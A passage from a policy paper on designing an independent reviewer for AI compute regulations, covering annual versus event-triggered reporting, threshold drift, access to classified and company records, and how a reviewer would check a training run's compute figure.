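The phrase "to the extent that", which comes from Australia, would let the reviewer examine the part of an energy law that makes data centres report their AI chips without taking on the rest of energy policy. The Parliament of Australia's 2025 Act also addresses the British complaint about boundaries. It lists more than a dozen laws that the Monitor can definitely review and states that the list does not limit the general wording. A compute statute could do the same.

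Including proposals in the remit is more debatable, because it draws the reviewer into arguments about laws nobody has passed. But both of the Commerce Department's 2024 proposals apparently went no further, and a reviewer confined to laws in operation could not have commented on either. In a loose British precedent, the Home Office showed Anderson a draft bill on extremism in 2015, and he set out his concerns in a private letter. The government later dropped the bill, though he claims no particular credit.

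### Annual reports against the American record

Anderson called the yearly schedule a "legacy of the days, now gone" when Parliament voted every year on the terrorism powers, and he thought it excessive for some laws. For compute rules, the more serious problem is that a yearly report may arrive too late.

As a rough test on the American record, suppose a reviewer had reported on each calendar year at the speed of the British office. Anderson's report on 2011 came out in June 2012, about six months after the year ended, while the report on 2024 took seventeen months. The table applies both delays to the two main American measures, and also to the November 2026 rule and an export rule of September 2025. The export rule extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on American blacklists. It was not specific to AI, but the Federal Register (2025) notice suspending it shows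 how quickly the same bureau can change course.

| Measure | Dates | Year reviewed | Report after 6 months | Report after 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI | Issued 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 | 2023 | June 2024, order in force | May 2025, 4 months after revocation |
| Executive order on AI | As above | 2024 | June 2025, 5 months after revocation | May 2026, 16 months after revocation |
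| AI Diffusion Rule | Published 15 January 2025; enforcement dropped May 2025; rescinded 19 November 2026 | 2025 | June 2026, 13 months after enforcement was dropped | May 2027, 6 months after rescission |
| Ownership rule | Published 30 September 2025; suspended from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 | 2025 | June 2026, 7 months into the suspension | May 2027, after the planned end of the suspension |
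| Remote access rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | 2026 | June 2027 | May 2028 |

Of the reports on measures that have already ended or stalled, only one would have arrived while the measure it covered was fully in force. It would have covered the order's first nine weeks, before the White House announced that Commerce had begun to compel reports from developers. Starting the reporting year on the day of the order would not have helped, because the first year would have ended on 30 October 2024 and the report, after six months of writing, would have been finished at the end of April 2025, three months after the order ended.

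The AI Diffusion Rule would have been an even stranger subject for an annual review. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the date from which companies generally had to comply, but BIS dropped enforcement two days earlier. An annual reviewer would have spent months studying how the rule worked in practice, although it had hardly been applied.

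A late report can still be useful, since governments reuse ideas. The customer checks that Commerce proposed in 2024 came back in a narrower form in January 2026, and a study of the earlier draft might have improved them. But the British experience is not encouraging. In November 2013 the government commissioned Anderson to review deportations to countries that had promised not to mistreat the people sent back. Other reviews delayed him, and by the time he finished in February 2017 the practice had stopped. He thought any lasting value in the report lay largely in his co-author's section on international and comparative law.

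A reviewer can also report too early to have much to assess. Anderson had to review the first year of a power to strip people of British citizenship even if that left them stateless, but ministers had not used it. His 17-page report mostly covered the power's history and the problems it might cause later.

For the November 2026 rule, the dates suggest two reports. By April 2027, after the comment period and the licence deadline for existing data centres, a reviewer could count the licence applications, read several months of reports from exporters to the five named countries, and ask the Treasury and the National Security Council why they chose 12,000,000 TPP. That would be enough for a short report on whether companies understood the rule and whether its threshold had a reasoned basis. A useful second report, on whether the rule had reduced Chinese access to American chips, would probably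 have to wait until early 2028, after a year of licensing, because customers need time to move their work or restructure their contracts.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

A rule's effect can also change while its text stays the same. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the first model in its data to exceed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. It expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030 if the trend continues. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 covers more models. An earlier Epoch AI count found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

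These figures are for models, but the legal duties fall on developers. We can estimate the number of developers by assuming that there is one for every five models and that the number of models above 10^26 grows at a constant annual rate between Epoch AI's projections for 2027 and 2030. The number of models then grows by a factor of about 1.88 a year, the cube root of 200/30.

| Start of year | Models above 10^26 | Developers caught |
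|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30 | 6 |
| 2028 | 56 | 11 |
| 2029 | 106 | 21 |
| 2030 | 200 | 40 |

On these assumptions, the number of developers covered would pass 15 during 2028 without anyone amending the rule. BIS expected its September 2024 proposal to affect at most 15, but that proposal covered only American developers, while Epoch AI counts developers worldwide. Five models per developer is also a guess. At ten models each, the threshold would cover 20 developers in 2030 instead of 40. Epoch AI leaves out unannounced models, so the true numbers may be higher.

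Meanwhile, increasingly capable models can be trained with less compute than a fixed threshold. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has kept halving every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer in February 2027 could use 1.25 × 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 two years earlier. That run would be far below the old American threshold and only just above the European one.

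Thresholds based on chip speed also change in effect over time. As chips get faster, fewer of them add up to 12,000,000 TPP, so the November 2026 rule will apply to smaller and smaller groups of machines.

A fixed compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, responded to the September 2024 proposal with *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, which argued for performance-based thresholds that would change with capabilities and risks. But someone would still have to decide when to change them, and on what evidence. A reviewer could help under either system by publishing how many developers the threshold covers, how it compares with the largest known training run, and what the best models just below it can do.

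### Reporting when something changes

The simplest remedy is own-motion review, in which the reviewer starts work without waiting for a minister or legislature to ask. Australia's Monitor could previously do this only for a defined list of terrorism-related laws, according to the country's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security. In 2024, an independent review of the intelligence agencies recommended extending the power to any federal law on counter-terrorism or national security. The 2025 Act made that change and gave the Monitor "complete discretion" in using the office's powers.

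Britain's version is a little tighter, because the reviewer must tell ministers by 31 January each year which optional reviews are planned for that year. Advance notice is helpful, but a compute reviewer would need to be free to depart from the plan. For example, BIS published a rule in January 2025 and decided in May to abandon it, and few people could have planned a review of that decision in January.

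Discretion also allows long gaps between reviews. After 2015 Anderson no longer had to report every year on the orders that restrict terrorism suspects' movements or freeze their assets. Urgent commissions took up his time, and when he wrote in 2017, nobody had reported on either kind of order for nearly three years. Nobody had reported at all on two powers that Parliament created in 2015. A compute statute should therefore set a minimum frequency, perhaps a review of every major measure every two years.

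Short reports on single events can be written very quickly. On 11 September 2014 the coalition government asked Anderson to decide whether officials should again be able to move terrorism suspects away from their home towns, because it could not agree on the question itself. He delivered his report six days later, and the government accepted all ten recommendations, though it carried out one or two only in part. He could work that quickly because he had already been reporting on these powers and had notes of his meetings with people subject to them. A temporary evaluator would have had no such experience or notes to draw on. The report was so highly classified that the Home Office refused to publish even a redacted version, so the public never saw the evidence behind a significant change in the law.

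A statute could instead make certain changes trigger a review. The agency would have to tell the reviewer on the day it altered a threshold, added a country or class of customer, or stopped enforcing a rule. The reviewer would then have 90 days to publish a short report or explain why none was necessary. Anderson had about that long for the bulk powers review, in which his team questioned 85 intelligence officials and examined 60 case studies.

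The reviewer would need the option to decline to write a full report. Between January 2025 and November 2026, by a rough count, American officials issued, revoked, suspended, clarified or stopped enforcing relevant measures nine times, or about once every two and a half months. A reviewer who had to report in full each time would have no time for other work. A threshold's effect can also change without any such decision, so there should be a numerical trigger as well, such as a doubling in the number of companies covered. In the worked example, that would happen about every thirteen months.

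A report has more influence when the law it reviews has an expiry date and the report comes early enough to shape the replacement. To win the votes they needed from their coalition partners and the opposition to pass the emergency Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 within days, ministers agreed that it would expire at the end of 2016 and that Anderson would report by May 2015. That left about twenty months to write a replacement. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 carried out the great majority of his 125 recommendations, while the earlier yearly votes on terrorism powers had changed much less. Reform probably went further in 2016 because the government had to pass a new law or lose the power, and legislators had a detailed proposal in front of them.

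If the November 2026 rule expired after two years, a report due in March 2028 would leave Commerce eight months to replace it. But Commerce could reissue the same text, and if the rule lapsed by accident, restricted customers might sign long contracts before anyone restored the controls. Alternatively, the rule could stay in force, with Commerce required to reaffirm or replace the threshold after the reviewer reports and to publish its reasons. That would put less pressure on Commerce but avoid the risk of a lapse.

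### Whether constant review would unsettle companies

Companies plan data centres years ahead, and a new report every few months might make them wonder whether the rules were about to change again. Some might put off spending on compliance. Officials would have to answer the reviewer's questions while processing licences, and they might issue less guidance if every guidance document triggered a review. This last risk is the most serious, because companies needed more explanation from BIS after May 2025.

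But a report does not change any rules, and all nine American changes happened without a reviewer. A reviewer who reported in the summer of 2025 could have asked whether the November 2023 licence requirement still applied. BIS did not confirm that it did until May 2026. Anderson thought it was also useful to say when a law was working well, and a company deciding whether to build in Malaysia might be reassured to read that a threshold was based on good evidence and had no obvious need to change.

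The reviewer could also reduce the burden by publishing a programme each January, using information companies have already filed before asking for more, and not reopening a question within a year unless the facts have changed. The remit would also cover unpublished enforcement policy, so officials would gain little by withholding guidance.

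## Access to government secrets, company records and customer data

A reviewer with a wide remit still needs access to evidence, and most evidence about compute is privately held. Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether 12,000,000 TPP is a sensible threshold for the November 2026 rule. Any intelligence assessment behind the number would be classified. The number of chips in each data centre and how heavily customers use them are proprietary data that operators keep from competitors. Cloud providers' account files contain customers' names, owners and payment details, and the customers may not know that a reviewer wants to read them.

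A security clearance makes the reviewer eligible to see only government secrets, and the department holding a document usually still has to agree that the reviewer needs it. Clearance does not oblige companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to share anything. To get proprietary data from an unwilling company, the reviewer needs a legal power to demand it. For customer records, the reviewer may also need a law that overrides privacy rules, because a provider may not have the right to share them even if it wants to.

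The Stored Communications Act, an American statute of 1986, forbids companies that offer computing or storage to the public from voluntarily giving a government body their records about a customer, with a few exceptions such as the customer's consent. A federal reviewer couldn't get these records just by asking, even if the provider were willing. An agency with subpoena powers can demand basic details, including the customer's name, address, session times and means of payment. Most other records require a court order, and the contents of stored files generally require a warrant. The Act does not stop providers from giving customer records to private persons, so a professor might get more from a cooperative provider than an official could. But a reviewer with a statutory post would probably count as part of the government.

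Customer records can also contain the customer's own trade secrets. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes what the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have required providers to report about foreign customers training large models. This included the expected amount of compute, the start and completion dates, information about the model, and any security breaches that could have exposed its weights. A reviewer who demanded such a file from a cloud provider would be obtaining the customer's secrets from another company.

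### Why a secret benchmark needs a cleared reader

Security clearance still matters, and the US executive order of June 2026 has made it matter more. Anyone can read a compute threshold in the law, and outsiders such as Epoch AI can estimate which models exceed it, but the order uses a classified benchmark instead. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that a developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners.

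The benchmark that determines which models qualify for this scheme is classified, so legislators trying to judge whether the scheme works cannot find out which developers it covers. If a developer stays out, they cannot tell whether it is refusing or has no model that qualifies. Officials could also make the benchmark harder to meet, so that fewer models qualify, without outsiders noticing. Because the order is mainly about cybersecurity, the benchmark might also overlook models that are dangerous in other ways. On this argument, someone with clearance has to read the benchmark and tell the legislature what it covers.

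The argument for a reader with a security clearance is sound, but that reader need not be a new reviewer. Members of Congress see some classified material because of their office, and some of their staff hold clearances. The government could also publish part of the benchmark. And because the scheme is voluntary, a badly designed test would harm developers less than a badly designed law. But congressional committees lack time, and they have no one whose job is to publish a view every time the test changes.

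To judge whether the benchmark picks out the right models, the reviewer would need not only clearance but also access to particular models' scores, which may reveal developers' proprietary data. Cooper and colleagues note that the order calls for confidentiality and intellectual property protections, which could prevent the reviewer from seeing those scores unless officials wrote in an exception. The reviewer could still publish, without revealing the test, how many models developers had submitted, how many had qualified, and whether each revision of the benchmark had raised or lowered the number that qualified.

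### Asking and compelling

British reviewers rely on convention and the threat of a public outcry to get government secrets. Anderson had a room in the Home Office, where he read confidential papers about one day a week. He interviewed officials and observed operational meetings. He described his authority as "anchored largely in trust and convention" and wrote that successive reviewers had received what they needed.

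Australia's Monitor can summon a person to a hearing or demand information or documents by written notice, according to the 2021 text of the Monitor's Act in the Federal Register of Legislation. The person must have at least 14 days to comply. Refusing without a reasonable excuse carries up to six months in prison, a fine of 30 penalty units, or both. The official explanation of the original bill (Federal Register of Legislation, 2009) likens the offences to contempt. The Act has changed since 2021, but the current version in the Register keeps the same headings for the sections on gathering information.

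Convention would probably work badly on a company that has no obligation to the reviewer. Ministers have to answer to Parliament, but a cloud provider answers to its shareholders and customers. Some companies would cooperate anyway, to protect their reputation or to get a rule changed, but they would be an unrepresentative group. For example, a provider that thought the threshold was too low would willingly share its records, while one with a dozen Chinese customers just below 12,000,000 TPP would have good reason to delay.

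The Australian powers are more promising because they apply to any "person", not only officials. They could also help companies that are willing to cooperate, because someone who hands over a document in response to a notice commits no offence under Australian secrecy laws, and a company can tell its customers that it had no choice. But the powers were evidently not written for cloud providers and would need several changes.

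The fine is far too small. At recent rates, 30 penalty units are worth about A$10,000. Australian courts can generally fine a company up to five times the individual maximum, which would be about A$50,000, roughly the price of one or two high-end AI chips. A prison sentence would worry an individual executive, but prosecutors would probably hesitate to seek one in a dispute over paperwork. A fine proportional to revenue would work better.

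The Act also accepts self-incrimination as a reasonable excuse for refusing to answer or to produce a document. Australian courts do not let companies claim the ordinary privilege against self-incrimination, but the Act's wording covers any "person", so a company might try to use the excuse. This could keep a compute reviewer from seeing files that show a breach, which may be the most useful ones. American export law handles this better. Individuals cannot refuse the Commerce Department's demands on this ground, but those who claim the privilege receive immunity, which limits how prosecutors can use what they were forced to reveal.

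Company secrets have little explicit protection under the 2021 text. The Monitor must agree security arrangements with the agency that supplies classified or operationally sensitive documents, and must return the documents promptly, but has no matching duty for a company's documents. The Monitor must also leave certain material about security operations, foreign relations and cabinet discussions out of public reports, but this list doesn't cover trade secrets. A company's lawyers would want a written duty to protect them, even though any Monitor would presumably be careful.

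### What confidentiality law allows today

Governments already hold some of the data a reviewer would want, but they obtained most of it under laws that restrict who else may see it. The Biden administration collected its reports on training runs under the Defense Production Act. Section 705 of the act, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. If a company asks for confidential treatment, nobody may publish or disclose its information unless the president decides that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

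An outside reviewer therefore could not read those reports today without a presidential decision. The reviewer would also have difficulty using the government's power to demand new ones, because section 705 allows demands only for enforcing or administering the Act, and checking whether a reporting rule works well would be hard to justify as either.

The Act may also have changed recently. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gave 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for most of the Act's powers and described a bill to extend them by five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not include section 705 in its list of sections that never expire. On 8 October 2026 the government announced up to $150 million of funding under the Act, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department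 to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Congress extended the Act. In any case, section 705 keeps the information power in force for two years after the Act ends, so until at least September 2028.

Export controls have a different confidentiality rule, set out in the *Enforcement* section of the Export Control Reform Act in the U.S. Code. It covers licence applications, advisory opinions, investigation files and anything companies submit under a reporting requirement, so it should cover the monthly reports under the November 2026 rule. The Commerce Department must withhold all of this from the public, even in response to freedom-of-information requests, unless the Secretary decides that release is in the national interest.

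But the Act lets some people outside the department see this information. A congressional committee with jurisdiction can get it if the committee's chairman or senior minority member asks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can also get it, subject to the usual limits on its access. Commerce can also share licensing and enforcement information with other federal agencies case by case. A reviewer inside the GAO could therefore already read most of these files, while a private individual with the same clearance could not. The GAO may pass confidential submissions only to Congress, so its public reports would have to leave them out.

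In Europe, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and classified information. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article does not provide for an independent reviewer. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and these experts could see confidential material, but they would answer the Commission's questions rather than their own. Because of the duty to delete, notifications from the Act's first years may no longer exist when someone reviews it later, so the Commission would need to keep at least anonymous statistics.

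| Law | Data | Could an outside reviewer receive it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Reports that developers filed under the 2023 executive order | Only after a presidential decision |
| Export Control Reform Act | Licence applications, advisory opinions, monthly export reports | A reviewer inside the GAO could; one in another federal agency might, case by case; a private person would need the Commerce Secretary's decision |
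| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Notifications of large training runs, technical documentation | Apparently not, except as an expert working for the Commission |

A compute statute would have to override these rules explicitly. Its access provisions could be as short as this:

> (1) An agency must give the reviewer any record it holds about a measure within 14 days of a request, despite any other confidentiality law. (2) The reviewer may require a developer, data-centre operator or cloud provider to supply information that no agency can supply. (3) Nobody breaks a secrecy law, a privacy law or a contract by complying. (4) A company has 14 days to ask a judge to narrow or cancel a demand. If it loses and still refuses, the court may fine it in proportion to its revenue. (5) Individuals may not refuse to answer on the ground that the answer might incriminate them, but prosecutors may not use the answer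 against them. (6) The reviewer may not publish trade secrets or identify customers, and may not give a company's records to an agency for enforcement.

The first clause covers records rather than briefings because briefings alone left Anderson unable to judge the government's case for secret evidence. The second borrows from section 705, which requires officials to first make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. Secrets from other governments would need separate treatment because a national statute cannot override those governments' control over them.

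The ban on passing records to the agency is the most debatable part. A reviewer might learn that a data centre was breaking the law and be unable to name it. But if every visit could end in a penalty, companies would fight every demand in court, and the reviewer would become a second enforcement agency. The reviewer could still report that several customers of one provider seemed to have the same owner, and the agency could then investigate with its own powers.

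### Cleared staff inside Huawei

Britain has let security-cleared staff examine a company's most valuable secrets before. In 2010 Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. British phone companies were buying Huawei's equipment, and the government wanted to know whether it had weaknesses that China or anyone else could exploit.

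Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who needed a high level of British security clearance. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that Huawei employees were vouching for Huawei's products. It wanted staff from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to do the work. A government review that December left the staff on Huawei's payroll, partly to preserve their access to its code and engineers, but recommended an Oversight Board. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

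The staff could read Huawei's source code and test its equipment. From 2015, the Oversight Board published annual reports that described the problems in general terms, without telling attackers how to exploit them. In its harsh 2019 report, the board said the staff had found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in one product, which suggested that Huawei had poor control over its own code. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, blamed bad engineering, not interference by the Chinese state.

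Huawei's money evidently did not prevent criticism, perhaps because Huawei did not control the board. The larger difficulty was confirming that the staff had read the right source code. A process called a build turns source code into the machine code that equipment runs, so the staff needed to repeat the build and get the same machine code that was running in British networks. Huawei's build process was too complicated and inconsistent for them to do this reliably. However carefully they read, the board could therefore give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

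A compute reviewer could face the same problem. A data centre might provide usage logs that look complete, but the reviewer would still need a way to check that they came from the machines in question and covered all of them. Access to the secret logs is not enough if the company also controls how they are matched to the hardware.

Huawei accepted the arrangement because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain, and export licences could give an American reviewer similar leverage. The Export Control Reform Act already authorises checks both before the Commerce Department grants a licence and after the chips have shipped, including investigations abroad. Commerce could make each licence conditional on the data centre also admitting the reviewer. This condition would cover foreign sites that an American subpoena might not reach. It would not cover data centres that never apply for a licence,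 and the agency under review would have to write it unless Congress did.

### Four levels of access

A reviewer could answer many questions without seeing a company's most sensitive records. Under a graded scheme, the reviewer would start with statistics and could see more sensitive records only after writing down which question was still open. That question might be, for example, whether Chinese customers are splitting their work between accounts to stay below 12,000,000 TPP.

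The reviewer would begin by asking each large provider how many customers from the listed countries fall into each band of computing power, without naming them. Suppose the providers together report 20 customers using up to 3 million TPP, 12 using between 3 and 6 million, 8 between 6 and 9 million, 30 between 9 and 12 million, and 2 above the threshold. The cluster of 30 looks suspicious, though it might have an innocent explanation, such as a popular rental package of that size. If the numbers had fallen steadily from band to band, the reviewer could reasonably have stopped there.

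Published statistics can reveal confidential figures when they cover only a few companies. If a report says that three operators have 90,000 chips in total, an operator with 40,000 knows that its two rivals have 50,000 between them. With only two operators, each could work out the other's exact figure. The reviewer might see precise totals but publish only ranges, and only for groups of at least five companies.

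The reviewer would next read the account files of all 30 customers near the threshold, with codes in place of names, and check whether any share an owner or a bank account. The reviewer would also take a random sample of files from the much larger group of customers that providers had judged to be outside the rule. If 5% of those judgements were wrong, a sample of 60 files would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). The reviewer would need about 300 files to have the same chance of detecting an error rate of 1%. The reviewer must choose the files, because a provider could leave out any that reflect badly on it.

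Suppose nine of the 30 customers pay from the same bank account. The reviewer would then visit the data centres and read the usage logs, which record which accounts used which chips and when, to see whether the nine were working together. A company engineer would run the searches on a screen that the reviewer could read but not copy from. The company could ask the reviewer to keep trade secrets out of the published report, but it could not change the findings. Before leaving, the reviewer would record a cryptographic hash of each log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file later. The hash could not show that the original log was accurate.

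The reviewer would copy the logs only as a last resort, if the analysis would take weeks or there was reason to fear that somebody would delete them. The copy would cover only the nine accounts and the relevant dates, stay on an encrypted machine with no network connection, and be deleted on a fixed date. The company could go to a judge before the reviewer copied anything. If somebody seemed likely to delete the logs, the court could hold a sealed copy while it decided.

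Under Section 705, a company can keep its original records where they are if it supplies a certified copy or agrees a statement of their contents with the government. The agreed statement is useful because it avoids copying the records. If the reviewer only needs to know how many chips an account used on a certain day, a statement is enough, provided the reviewer has seen the log behind it.

### Leaks, privacy and false records

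Companies would worry about leaks even with these limits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), commenting on the quarterly reporting proposal, called the reported information "highly sensitive" and asked the government to keep the reports confidential and secure and to exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. A reviewer who visited several competing developers would know things about the industry that no single company knows, and the office would be an obvious target for spies. Keeping few copies would reduce the amount of information they could steal. A statute should also extend the freedom-of-information exemption to the reviewer's own notes, because the existing exemption covers information obtained under the export control law and might not protect those notes.

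On-site reading does less to protect trade secrets from the reviewer's staff, who will remember what they read. People who can interpret usage logs are likely to have worked for AI companies and may want to return. A $10,000 fine like the one in section 705 is small compared with the value of a competitor's training plans. A one- or two-year ban on joining a competitor of any company they had inspected would help, but would also make staff harder to recruit.

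The Chamber also complained about the workload. The Bureau of Industry and Security had estimated 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each, which the Chamber's members thought was too low. Visits from a reviewer would add to the companies' workload, which is another reason to start with data that an agency already has.

Customers have a separate complaint, because they have no say in what their provider hands over. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans for cloud checks and AI reporting raised privacy and trade-secret concerns. Replacing names with codes would meet part of this objection, as would a firm rule that the reviewer may see how much computing a customer used but not the customer's models or data. A reviewer might also improve customers' privacy. In the earlier example, a provider reported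 300 customers, most of them weather forecasters and film studios. Those customers would gain if a reviewer read a few dozen of their files and got the agency to stop collecting the rest.

The hardest objection to answer is that nearly all this evidence comes from the companies under examination. The provider writes the logs and often relies on customers for the rest. Allison and Triolo expected cloud companies to have to ask customers about matters such as safety testing and past security breaches. Under the November 2026 rule, a customer with a concealed Chinese parent company might appear in every file as an ordinary company from Singapore, and a reviewer could read the whole file and learn only what the customer had told the provider.

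Comparing a company's records with those of other companies would help the reviewer. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, proposed a registry of large groups of advanced chips in the United States.

Chip makers would report large sales, data centres would report the type and number of chips they run, and developers would report which hardware they used. If a manufacturer had sold a data centre 20,000 chips and the data centre's logs covered only 12,000, the reviewer would know to ask about the other 8,000. Chaudhry also suggested security features on the chips that could confirm their location and use, and a confidential channel for workers who believe their employer's reports are misleading.

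A registry would show that chips exist, but not who is really renting them. Employees are more likely to know, so a reviewer should be able to hear from them directly and protect their identities. The proposed registry would cover only the United States, while the November 2026 rule applies to data centres anywhere. For foreign sites, the reviewer would have to rely more on manufacturers' sales records and whatever inspection rights the export licences contain.

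## Technical expertise and how a compute figure is checked

Even with complete logs, a reviewer still has to turn them into the number that the law uses. For a training run, the calculation is short:

> total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. On a large cluster it stays well below 100%, because chips lose time waiting for data and for each other.

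Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so at full speed the cluster would perform about 1.56 × 10^26 operations. The developer says utilisation was 40%, which gives 6.2 × 10^25 operations, well below a reporting threshold of 10^26. If utilisation was actually above about 64%, the run would cross the threshold and the developer would have to report it.

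The reviewer can check the number of chips and the dates against invoices and electricity bills. Utilisation is harder to check because the developer measures it with its own software. An experienced engineer would be surprised by 65%, since large clusters training in 16-bit numbers usually manage about 35% to 45%. But engineers measure utilisation in two ways. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. "Model FLOP utilisation" counts only the arithmetic that the model strictly requires, while "hardware FLOP utilisation" includes the recalculation, which can raise the figure by up to a third. A developer whose chips ran at 65% hardware utilisation could therefore truthfully report 49%. Total compute would be 7.6 × 10^25 using the 49% figure and 1.01 × 10^26 using the 65% figure, so the duty to report would depend on which measure the law refers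 to.

The reviewer can also estimate the total without looking at the cluster. Training takes roughly six operations per model weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 operations, close to the developer's figure. If the data records showed 34 trillion tokens, the total would be about 1.02 × 10^26, and the reviewer would have good reason to doubt the 40%. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, so the reviewer would have to count only those, or the estimate could be several times too high. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models describe both methods.

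### Precision, split runs and later training

Chips work faster when they use fewer bits for each number. An H100's top speed roughly doubles when it moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. If the developer in the example did all its arithmetic in 8 bits and reached 40% of the higher speed, the total would be 1.24 × 10^26 operations. A threshold measured in operations counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, even though it does less work. TPP avoids this problem by accounting for the number of bits. Real training runs mix precisions, so the reviewer would need to know how much of the arithmetic used each.

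A developer could also split a run by stopping after 45 days, saving the model, and starting a "new" run from the saved copy, perhaps at another site or under a subsidiary's name. Even at 65% utilisation, each half would use only about 5 × 10^25 operations, so a rule that counted each run separately would miss both. The EU counts a model's cumulative training compute, and California adds later fine-tuning to the original run, but officials would still have to discover that the two runs produced one model.

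Developers now use much of their compute after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the better attempts. Another 60 days of this on the same cluster, at 40% utilisation, would add 4.1 × 10^25 operations and bring the total to 1.04 × 10^26. If only a quarter of that extra compute went into adjusting the model's weights and the rest into producing the attempts, a developer might argue that the law covers only that quarter, which would make the total 7.3 × 10^25. The EU AI Act's introductory text counts the generation of synthetic training data, which suggests that the attempts count too, though a lawyer could contest this.

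| Question | Possible totals in the example | Records that would settle it | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard did the chips work? | 6.2 × 10^25 at 40%; 1.01 × 10^26 at 65% | Speed measurements from the training software, counters on the chips, token counts | Running large clusters |
| How precise was the arithmetic? | 6.2 × 10^25 in 16 bits; 1.24 × 10^26 in 8 bits | Training code and settings, counters on the chips | Numerical computing |
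| Was it one run or two? | 5 × 10^25 for each half; 1.01 × 10^26 together | History of saved models, job schedules, transfers between sites | Model training, forensic accounting |
| Does later training count? | 6.2 × 10^25 without it; 7.3 × 10^25 or 1.04 × 10^26 with it | Logs showing tokens produced and tokens used to adjust weights | Reinforcement learning, statutory interpretation |

### Whether one lawyer could do this

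A senior lawyer could follow every step above once somebody explained it, but would find it harder to know what to ask for. A lawyer who had never run a cluster might accept "40%" because it sounded precise, and not ask which kind of utilisation the developer meant.

The British office relies on one part-time person. A law professor sent Anderson reading lists and a junior official arranged his visits, but he otherwise worked alone. He admitted that he did not do justice to some topics as a result. But he based every conclusion on what he had read and whom he had met, so it was clear that the opinions were his own.

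Members of the House of Lords suggested a panel in 1984, but the government rejected the idea on security grounds. Anderson accepted that a panel could bring more varied approaches and perhaps more authority. But he thought that dividing the work would give each member a narrower view, that a group would struggle to maintain the personal relationships the job depends on, and that good candidates might not want to sit on a committee. At worst, reports could become "the bland products of compromise". He also opposed making the post full-time, because a reviewer with another career is harder to pressure.

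Officials and companies would probably speak more frankly to one person they had come to trust than to a changing group. A divided panel could also report that utilisation was "between 40% and 65%", which would be accurate but too wide to be useful. The argument that one person could cover the whole range of subjects is weaker here, because hardly anyone knows enough about export law, chip design and reinforcement learning.

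Panels can also end up with too few members for a quorum. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board normally has five members and needs three for a quorum. In April 2026 it had only one when it published a report on a major surveillance law, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board issued the report, which favoured the surveillance programme, under a "Sub-Quorum Policy", and readers had to decide how much authority to give it.

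Anderson brought in technical help when he needed it. His team for the 2016 bulk powers review included a specialist who questioned GCHQ's technical staff about their newest capabilities. For the *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023), he worked with a barrister and a technical consultant, both with security clearance.

A compute office could similarly have one named reviewer who decides what to investigate and signs the reports, with engineers working alongside. A statute could let the senior engineer publish a separate note on any calculation they disagree with. This would make it harder for the reviewer to overrule the engineers secretly or play down a real dispute.

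### Technical experts in existing oversight bodies

The consultant on Anderson's 2023 review came from the Technology Advisory Panel, which belongs to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). IPCO inspects how British police and intelligence agencies use surveillance powers, and many warrants need its judges' approval. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Commissioner appoints as many panel members as the work requires.

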